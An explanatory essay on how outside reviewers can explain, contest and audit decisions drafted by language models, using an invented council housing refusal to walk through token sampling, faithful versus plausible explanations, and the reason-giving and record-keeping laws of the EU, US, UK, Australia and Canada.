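# Explaining and auditing the outputs of generative AI for outside reviewers

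## What is being explained, to whom, and for what purpose?

A language model is a computer system that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Public bodies and companies use such models to summarise files, suggest decisions and draft the letters that announce them. When a decision goes against somebody, an outside reviewer, meaning someone who neither made the decision nor built the system, may have to work out whether it should stand. The reviewer may be the person affected, an adviser, a judge, an ombudsman or an auditor. Helping these reviewers draws on older research by computer scientists into explaining the predictions of opaque models, and on a long debate among administrative lawyers about what reasons officials owe the public. The two groups often mean different things by "explanations" and "reasons".

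An invented case illustrates the differences. Ms Marsh rents a damp flat with her son. In March she gives up the tenancy, and in April, with nowhere to live, she applies to her council for housing. She encloses a letter from her GP about the boy's asthma. The council's rules deny long-term housing to anyone who deliberately left a home they could reasonably have stayed in. A housing officer pastes the form, the GP's letter and the rules into a language model, adds that she seems to have left on purpose, and asks for a draft decision. The model returns "Refuse" and a paragraph of reasons: Ms Marsh ended her tenancy by choice, and the damp was not bad enough to make it unreasonable to stay. The officer signs the draft, which contains nothing about the GP's letter.

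Stein (2026), in *Hi, how can I help?*, reported that Lewisham council in London had rolled out Microsoft's Copilot assistant to its staff without a published AI policy. Amandeep Bains, writing for Local Government Lawyer, sees AI gradually entering homelessness decisions and fears that a procedure meant to protect vulnerable people will become a formality.

### How the model produced "Refuse"

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. The software first assembles the prompt, which is everything the model takes as input. The prompt includes the officer's text, preceded by a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software adds silently. (The one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long.) A neural network then assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In the textbook's example, after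 "So long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

The software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Suppose that for Ms Marsh's file "Refuse" had a probability of 0.7 and "Grant" 0.3. Then about three in ten runs on the same file would produce "Grant", followed by a paragraph in favour of granting, quite possibly as fluent as the one she received.

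In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, given a prompt x, is

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

If w₁ is "Refuse", every later factor is conditioned on "Refuse", including the factors for the words that give the reasons. This doesn't prove that the reasons are an afterthought, because the network may have registered the end of the tenancy before it produced its first word, and the same fact may then have shaped the paragraph. But a sentence that begins with "because" is generated in the same way as the rest of the text and is not a readout of the computation.

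Many current models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that the final answer depends on. Outsiders rarely get to read it. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company never returns the raw text. It offers a summary written by a different model, and its newer models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with hidden reasoning and a summary on request. A council that rents either company's models can therefore file at most a summary, but it could keep the original reasoning if it ran an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has released, on its own machines.

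A lender might use a fixed formula for credit scores that starts at 500, adds 10 for each year at the current address, and subtracts 80 for each missed payment. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 520. An applicant with four years at their address and one missed payment scores 460. That sum fully explains the refusal, and anyone can redo it by hand and see that the score would have been 540 without the missed payment. A language model also works by arithmetic, but with far more numbers. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and no single parameter stands for damp or for rent.

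### Four answers to "why was I refused?"

Ms Marsh could be asking for a causal explanation, a justification, a decision record or verification that the refusal is correct. A council can supply any one of these without supplying the others.

A causal explanation is a true account of what made the system produce this output rather than another. Suppose an engineer runs the file fifty times as the officer submitted it and gets "Grant" 15 times. She then deletes the officer's remark about leaving on purpose, runs it fifty more times, and gets "Grant" 45 times. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one part of the input and reruns the model to see whether the output changes. Here it shows that the remark made "Grant" much less likely. That doesn't justify the refusal, because an officer's hunch is not a ground for refusal under the rules. It also doesn't settle whether the refusal was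 wrong, since the hunch may have been right.

Justification means the facts and rules that make the refusal acceptable, whether or not they helped cause it. For example, the council may hold an inspection report, which the model never received, that found the damp slight and easy to repair. A solicitor who knew nothing about language models could build a respectable case on that report, though whether a council may rely on grounds it found later is a legal matter. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) likewise distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that the official and the person affected may disagree about what a useful justification would be. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification"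 more broadly, to concern whether an institution should be using the model at all, across everyone it might affect. In Ms Marsh's case, the narrower sense matters because she is contesting a single decision.

Suppose the council kept the form, the GP's letter, the full prompt, the model version, the output, the officer's name and the time he signed. It would have an excellent decision record but might still not know why the model produced "Refuse". Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if somebody working from nothing but that record and its cited documents could explain the decision, see how far it reaches, re-derive it (or see why nobody can), and challenge it. The definition deliberately doesn't require the decision to be right, because a good record of a bad decision lets a reviewer find the mistake. A neat record can still be false, and a procedure that reads only the record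 will give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form.

Verifying an output does not require access to the model. Suppose a second officer who has not seen the output works through the file and the rules and also arrives at a refusal. That is decent evidence that the output was correct, and she could produce it even if the council had deleted the prompt and retired the model. But if she reports only that she agrees, Ms Marsh knows the result was checked and still has no reason for it that she can dispute. The check also shows less when the decision depends on judgement. The date a tenancy ended is either right or wrong, but two careful officers can differ on whether it was "reasonable to stay", so the second officer may have shown only that refusal was one of the acceptable answers.

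### Faithful and plausible

The paragraph under the word "Refuse" is a set of stated reasons, text offered as the grounds for a decision. Stated reasons are plausible if they convince people, and faithful if they accurately reflect the process that led to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made these the field's usual terms for the distinction. Both words were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg insisted that researchers define and test faithfulness separately, because many papers were measuring one property and claiming the other.

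Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst case there, because the judge acts on them with confidence. The officer is in a similar position. If his own remark largely determined the output, the paragraph about damp is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the one thing he'd want to know, that the model was largely repeating his opinion. A faithful paragraph would have cited the remark. That would convince nobody as a ground for refusing someone a home, but it would be far more useful to Ms Marsh.

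People can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to how a model works just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge this, they wouldn't need the explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful when the people who read it make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although every highlight was false as an account of how the system worked. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, because an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer.

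Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. An explanation of a housing decision might acceptably omit a faint influence of word order, but it shouldn't omit the officer's remark, given the fifty-run test above.

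### What the model was there to do

Ms Marsh's letter could have come about in three ways, and it would look the same in each. If the council's system sent out the model's text without anyone reading it first, the model made the decision. If the officer read the draft, weighed it against the file and then signed it, the model made a recommendation. If the officer had already decided, or a fixed points formula had produced the result, the model only put that decision into words.

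What needs to be explained, however, depends on the model's role. If the model makes the decision, the causes of its output are the causes of the decision. If it only recommends a decision, someone also has to find out what the officer did with the recommendation. An official can misuse a good recommendation or compensate for a bad one. Huang and Grote assume full automation to avoid this problem, which they think deserves its own paper. If the model only writes up the officer's decision, its inner workings explain only the wording, and the text is faithful if it matches the officer's reasons. Unless the officer typed those reasons into the prompt, the model could only supply grounds that fit the result.

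Help with wording is sometimes, but not always, clerical. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes the ChatGPT transcripts of a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia. Among other things, the manager asked ChatGPT to reword an email so that it would not sound as if the law had been broken.

Other uses fit the three roles badly. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, concerns two generative tools that the UK Home Office uses in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy. For a reviewer, a summary raises most of the same questions as a recommendation, because an official who relies on it may never learn what it left out. The Home Office does not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case. A tool's role can also change in practice. If an officer with forty files signs whatever the tool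 recommends, the recommendation has become the decision, which is close to what Bains fears.

### Who is asking

Reviewers differ in what reaches them and in what they have to show. The table uses Ms Marsh's case.

| Reviewer | Normally sees | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Marsh | The decision letter and her own papers | Enough to demand a review |
| Her adviser | The same, plus whatever the council discloses | A specific error to point to |
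| Judge | The evidence and arguments of both sides | Grounds to overturn the decision or uphold it |
| Ombudsman | The complaint, both sides' comments, the council's documents | Evidence of fault in how the council decided |
| Auditor | Many files, sometimes the system itself | A pattern across cases |

An English council that turns down a homeless applicant must fully explain its reasons in writing, and the applicant has 21 days to ask for a review (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, *Coventry City Council (24 010 723)*). Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision, and to trigger one, Ms Marsh only has to show a serious possibility of error. The missing GP's letter would be enough, and she can spot it without knowing anything about neural networks. But she has to spot it herself, and the council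 may benefit if she doesn't.

Getting the refusal overturned is harder. The paragraph doesn't mention the GP's letter, which suggests but doesn't prove that nobody considered it. *Conceptualising Contestability* leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to challenge a decision is also sufficient for the review that follows. Here it probably isn't, because a judge would want to know what the officer read and what he made of it, and neither the refusal letter nor the model can supply that.

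The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against English councils, has a different task and cannot question the outcome of a decision unless there was fault in how the council made it (*Nottingham City Council*, 25 000 183). So an investigator would care less about a second officer's confirmation that the refusal was correct than about evidence that somebody had read the GP's letter. In *London Borough of Hounslow* (25 010 158), a homelessness complaint, the investigator worked from the complaint, the complainants' comments, and the comments and documents the council provided. In a case like Ms Marsh's, an investigator would see the officer's remark only if the council had kept the prompt and handed it over.

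An auditor starts from many files. She might find that the council refuses applicants from one estate twice as often as others with similar facts. No single letter could reveal that pattern, and finding it would not win Ms Marsh's case. Huang and Grote likewise argue that a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against one person, and that it can harm a group without harming every member. The auditor therefore needs records kept in a comparable form, and enough of them to catch failures that affect few people. Open Rights Group found that subject experts at the Home Office checked 0.3% of the asylum summaries generated between April and July. An error that affected only a small group of claimants could easily be among the summaries they did not check.

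## What reasons does the law require for automated decisions?

Most of the rules that would apply to Ms Marsh's refusal letter are older than the software that drafted it. Legislators and judges made them to control officials, and few mention computers. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of giving reasons in law.

Giving reasons can improve the decision, because an official who expects to write reasons down tends to work more slowly and avoid results that would be hard to defend. It also supports due process, meaning a fair chance to know the case and answer it. Someone who has the grounds in writing can argue against them and judge whether an appeal is worth bringing. Giving reasons also respects the autonomy of the person affected, who gets an explanation as well as an order. That matters even in a supreme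 court, whose rulings nobody can appeal. Finally, it adds to the decision-maker's authority, since people accept a refusal more readily when it comes with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that these functions mostly depend on pressure that a human decision-maker feels, whereas a model has no reputation to protect and no colleagues to face. They conclude that explanations generated for the people affected serve the first three functions badly and the fourth very well. This worries them because fluent reasons lend authority to a decision even when the reasons are inaccurate.

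They are convincing about the first function. In Ms Marsh's case, a human could have felt the pressure, but he had a draft and so did not have to do the writing himself. They are less convincing about due process, because much of their evidence concerns charts and approximations that specialists used in 2023 and that a layperson could hardly read. A plain sentence telling an applicant that one missed payment sharply lowered her score would help her challenge the refusal, regardless of what produced it. European judges have based a right to an explanation almost entirely on this due process function.

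### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

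Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends largely on what "solely" means. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement had to be meaningful and "not a token review". An official who approves every score therefore does not take the decision outside Article 22. The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, holding that a German credit bureau's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A model's recommendation to an officer who nearly always follows it looks similar. However, *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, and if the model and the officer belonged to the same council, a court would probably just ask whether the officer's review was meaningful.

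Article 22 does not expressly grant a right to an explanation. The phrase appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding. Article 15(1)(h), on access to one's data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of an individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

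A mobile phone operator refused a woman known in the case as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more, and lost in 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed nothing further after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, refused to act because it thought CK had been told enough.

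CK sued again, and the Viennese court appointed an expert. He thought the company had to give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received gave her a very good credit standing, yet she had lost the contract because an assessment found she could not afford €10 a month.

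The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It derived this from the purpose of the access right, because people can't express their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons behind it.

The Court also ruled that a company can't comply simply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. A company using a language model would therefore fail to meet the requirement if it handed over the model's billions of parameters, or if it replied that nobody can explain a system that large.

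For credit profiling, the Court suggested that a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual test. The lender with the fixed formula could tell its applicant that she would have passed without the missed payment. A council could rerun a file with changed data, but it would have to report how often each result occurred, because the same file can produce both "Refuse" and "Grant". It could also vary the officer's remark that Ms Marsh left on purpose, since EU law treats an opinion about a person as that person's data. But if the software's standing instructions were to be strict with applicants, varying her data would never reveal this, so the council would have to disclose those instructions as part of the procedure.

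The word "actually" means that the explanation must be true. The Court of Justice of the EU told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the real result, including why that result differed from the one it had given CK. The Viennese court had feared that the right would be worthless if companies could supply false explanations, and it asked whether the information had to be full enough for CK to verify it herself. The Court of Justice did not require this. CK can check whether her personal data are correct, but she has no general right to the material that would prove the explanation true.

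A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the individual should see. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

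### Changes to the European rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, so it applies even where a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance.

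If Ms Marsh had applied in Vienna, Article 86 might have required the city to disclose that a model had recommended refusal and an officer had accepted the recommendation. She still might not have learned why the model recommended refusal. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare for an assessment or improve the result of work a human has already finished. A tool that writes up a decision an officer has already made could therefore be exempt, unless it profiles people.

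It's unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* described a proposal to delay high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those dates became law with an amendment in force since July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the European Commission's draft postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right began on 2 August 2026 as originally planned.

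A system counts as high-risk only under Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections, so an organisation can argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. An applicant can answer that the list in Annex III already exists and that Article 86 refers directly to it. The organisation's argument seems slightly better, because Article 86 requires the system to be high-risk as well as listed. For now, anyone advising an applicant should rely on something other than Article 86 if they can.

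In November 2025, the Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects in *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the same decision.

The member states' governments, who meet in the Council of the EU, seem not to want this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council had apparently dropped it from its first compromise text. A long list of GDPR amendments in the Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include Article 22 either. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* mentions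 no change to the rules on automated decisions. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. The Commission's wording could still return in those talks, but for now the existing Article 22 applies.

### American agencies and lenders

In the United States, the main rules apply to federal agencies, whether or not they use automation. In 1981 the road safety agency scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Manufacturers were planning to fit belts that owners could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unlawfully, in part because it never explained why it had not required airbags alone. An agency must examine the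 relevant data and rationally connect the facts it found to its decision. It fails to do this if it overlooks an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If an agency refused a request because it found the damp tolerable, but didn't address a doctor's letter about a child's asthma, the refusal would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

The constitutional guarantee of due process binds local benefits offices, even though they are not federal agencies. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), a case about stopping welfare payments, the Supreme Court required decision-makers to state their reasons and indicate the evidence they relied on.

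A second rule is that courts judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, though a successful challenge may still lead to the same decision with new reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, because the Commission thought earlier court rulings required this. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that they did not. Government lawyers argued that the Commission's own experience supported the order anyway, but the Court would not uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not given when it made the order. The Commission then issued essentially the same order, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

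*Chenery* bars an agency from defending a refusal with an inspection report that played no part in the decision, even if the report is good. It doesn't establish that the reasons the agency gave at the time were honest. The Supreme Court addressed honesty more directly in *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019). The commerce secretary had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question for other reasons and had looked for a department to request it, and the Court rejected his explanation as contrived. The case was exceptional, because American judges normally presume that officials acted properly and rarely let a challenger question them about their thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. Challengers therefore have few ways to expose false reasons, even though giving them is unlawful.

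Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

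Under the commentary, the lender can also pick the principal reasons from a score by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Take the formula that starts at 500 and the applicant who scored 460, with 40 points for her address and minus 80 for a missed payment. If people who narrowly passed averaged 60 points for their address and minus 35 for missed payments, she fell 20 points short on the first factor and 45 on the second, so the missed payment is the main reason. This works because the score is a sum of separate parts. A language model's "Refuse" has no such parts, so a lender using one would need another way to establish which facts mattered.

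In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that they could not just tick the nearest reason on the sample form. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to say more than "purchasing history". The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its status first. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

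### Britain

English law has no general duty to give reasons. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, explains in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that the duty arises where a statute imposes it or where fairness requires it. In *Doody*, a 1993 case about how long prisoners serving life sentences should be held, the House of Lords required the home secretary to show "how his mind is working". Ms Marsh can rely on a statute, the Housing Act 1996, which requires the council to explain its refusal in writing.

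English courts, like American ones, are suspicious of reasons given after a decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), another homelessness case, a council officer told the court that his real reasons differed from those in the decision letter. The Court of Appeal would not let the council substitute them. Officials may clarify their written reasons but ordinarily can't replace them. Courts have been more lenient where nobody gave reasons at the time, and Sales thinks they might extend that leniency to automated systems, which often can't give reasons immediately without slowing down. Sales still advises courts to look carefully at later reasons where the responsible official can't personally explain the system's result. The argument about speed doesn't apply to language models, which can produce reasons instantly, though those reasons may not be true.

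Other English doctrines concern how an official reached the decision. The rule against fettering discretion stops an official who has a choice from applying a policy blindly. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing to subsidise items costing less than £25 each, and the company had spent millions on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official also can't delegate the decision without legal authority, and must consider whatever the statute makes relevant.

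Sales worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly, which makes decisions consistent but handles unusual cases badly. This fits a points formula better than a language model, which may treat two identical files differently. A council using such a model could lose the consistency and still have an officer who never departs from the model's draft. Sales thinks using automation may be lawful if the official can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. Ms Marsh's officer would struggle to show that he had considered all the data if he never read the GP's letter.

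The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. Rijo notes that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that the organisation tells people about such decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data. The asthma letter would therefore make it harder for a council to automate Ms Marsh's case lawfully. A system that ignored the letter would avoid this difficulty, but the council would then have failed to consider the letter. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when interpreting the UK rules on access, but it does not bind them.

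### Australia and Canada

Australian common law has no general duty to give reasons. For many federal decisions, however, a person can request a written statement under a 1977 statute. The official must set out the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision, generally within 28 days. *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013) concerned a panel of doctors assessing an injured worker. The High Court held that the statute in that case required the panel to set out the reasoning it had actually used to reach its opinion, rather than defensible reasoning it could have used.

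*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) held that a minister who must consider a document has to direct an active intellectual process at it. Robert Tickner, the Australian federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, had blocked a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia to protect Aboriginal heritage. The statute required him first to consider a report and the representations attached to it. Some of the representations were in sealed envelopes and described beliefs that only women were supposed to read about. Tickner had a female adviser look at these and did not read them himself, so the Full Federal Court found that he had not considered them.

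Officials in Australia can still rely on summaries, within limits. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a department briefed a minister without mentioning a mining company's correction about the location of its uranium deposit. The High Court held that the minister had failed to consider a relevant matter, although he had no way of knowing about the omission. The same reasoning would apply to an official who relied on an AI-generated case summary that omitted a crucial document, even if the official acted in good faith.

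When a process is fully automated, there may also be no decision in the legal sense. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid by a certain date. The tax office later denied having decided this. Two of three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed that there was no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The ruling favoured the tax office over the taxpayer, who had relied on its letter.

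Canadian law puts most weight on the reasons themselves. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge reviewing a decision should normally begin with the official's reasons and ask whether they justify the result, given the evidence and the arguments made by the person affected. The judge can't uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying better reasons. The more serious the consequences, the more the official has to explain.

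That approach can leave the software unexamined. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a work permit applicant complained that immigration officials had used a processing tool called Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, and that the court's task was to judge whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had been involved. In Ms Marsh's case, a court taking this approach would examine the paragraph about damp closely but might never ask where it came from. A federal directive on automated decision-making partly fills this gap by requiring departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them.

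### What adequate reasons have in common

These rules bind different parties, but adequate reasons tend to have five properties under all of them. First, they are specific to the case. "Insufficient score" is not specific enough for an American credit notice, and "equal weighting" was not specific enough in Vienna. Ms Marsh learns very little about her own refusal from a sentence that would fit any applicant who had given up a tenancy.

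Reasons must also be true of the decision the official or system actually made. Regulation B, *Wingfoot* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* all require this explicitly. This requirement is the law's nearest equivalent to faithfulness, but the two differ because a court wants to know which considerations led to the result and does not expect an account of everything that happened in an official's brain. Courts will usually accept an unfaithful explanation that no one has reason to doubt, because most of them start from the written reasons.

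The third property is that the reasons existed when the decision was made, even if the person received them later. CK asked for her explanation afterwards, and the Australian statement also comes on request. Judges distrust a ground that somebody thought of only after a challenge had begun. If the council asked a model today why it refused Ms Marsh in April, the model would produce new text. By this standard, the council could not treat that text as its April reasons without evidence that it matched them.

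The person who receives the reasons must be able to understand them. This can conflict with accuracy, because fewer people can follow a fuller explanation of a complicated system. The Court of Justice accepted some loss of detail by requiring explanations to be concise, and Regulation B does the same by requiring only the principal reasons, but neither allows an explanation to be simplified until it is false.

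Lastly, reasons should let the person challenge the decision by showing which fact to correct, which evidence to add or which rule to dispute. The paragraph about damp would let Ms Marsh complain about the missing GP letter, but not about the officer's remark.

### When a human formally decides

The officer's signature removes some of these duties and leaves others untouched.

| Duty | Effect of a formal human decision |
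|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the explanation under Article 15(1)(h) | Generally fall away if the human's involvement was meaningful |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Fall away on the same condition |
| AI Act Article 86 | Remains for listed high-risk uses, once it can be used |
| US credit notices | Remain |
| *State Farm* and *Chenery* | Remain, for federal agencies |
| UK, Australian and Canadian duties to give reasons | Remain wherever a statute or fairness imposes them |
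| Duty to consider, and the rule against fettering | Remain, and apply to the human |
| Canada's federal directive | Remains if the system assisted the official |

The duties that stop applying when a human makes the final decision are mainly those written for automated decisions. Organisations therefore have an incentive to put a human at the end of the process, and the person affected can rarely tell how much that human did. The older duties are more robust because they apply whether or not a decision is automated. Ms Marsh should begin with the Housing Act, which entitles her to reasons whether a person or a machine wrote the draft.

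She also has the ordinary right under data protection law to a copy of her personal data, whether or not the decision was automated. The officer's remark that she seemed to have left on purpose is an opinion about her, so a request for her data should normally cover the remark and the prompt, if the council still has them.

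## What records does a later review need?

Ms Marsh can obtain the officer's remark only if the council saved the prompt in April and has not deleted it since. English law has no specific rule about saving prompts, so whether the council still has it probably depends on its retention policy. Other rules are more explicit about records of automated decisions, but most were not written with prompts in mind.

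### What the rules preserve

| Rule | What it preserves | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | At least six months |
| US Regulation B | Credit applications, the information used to assess them, and records of the refusal | 25 months, or 12 for most business credit |
| US administrative record | The material before a federal agency when it decided | No single period; each agency follows its own records schedule |
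| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Documentation of decisions and of the system | No period of its own; privacy rules generally protect personal information for two years after its last use in a decision |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A published description of the tool | None for individual decisions, which it does not cover |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Because there is no such list for a system that assesses benefit claims, a log showing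 that an officer ran the tool at 10:54 and received 212 tokens, but not the prompt or the answer, might arguably be enough.

The company that provides an AI system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the almost identical duty of the organisation that uses the system. A city that rents a language model controls what its own software saves, but the supplier may hold the only record of which version of the model produced an answer.

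A general-purpose chatbot may have no such logging, because its developer did not design it to decide who gets benefits. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider. A city whose staff pasted benefit claims into a chatbot could therefore be required to keep logs that it had no technical means of producing.

None of these duties applies yet, because they belong to the postponed high-risk rules. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to essential services, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for some existing systems. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to preserve data and documents. That power covers only systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. National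 authorities still supervise most organisations that rent a model.

Six months is also short, because the English ombudsman generally accepts complaints for 12 months after a person learns of the problem. Ms Marsh could complain in time and find that the evidence had gone. Logs also contain little about the human reviewer. Companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. A regulator would need the reviewer's name, evidence of their authority to decide and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

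American lenders must keep records for longer. Regulation B, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers any recorded information about a refusal, which lenders must normally keep for 25 months after notifying the applicant. If the lender owed no notice, for instance because the applicant withdrew, the CFPB's commentary counts from the application date. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the material for longer still, according to the copy of the rule on BankersOnline. The rule fairly clearly covers a prompt containing the applicant's finances, since this is information used to assess her. It less clearly covers the temperature setting or the software's standing instructions, since these concern no particular applicant.

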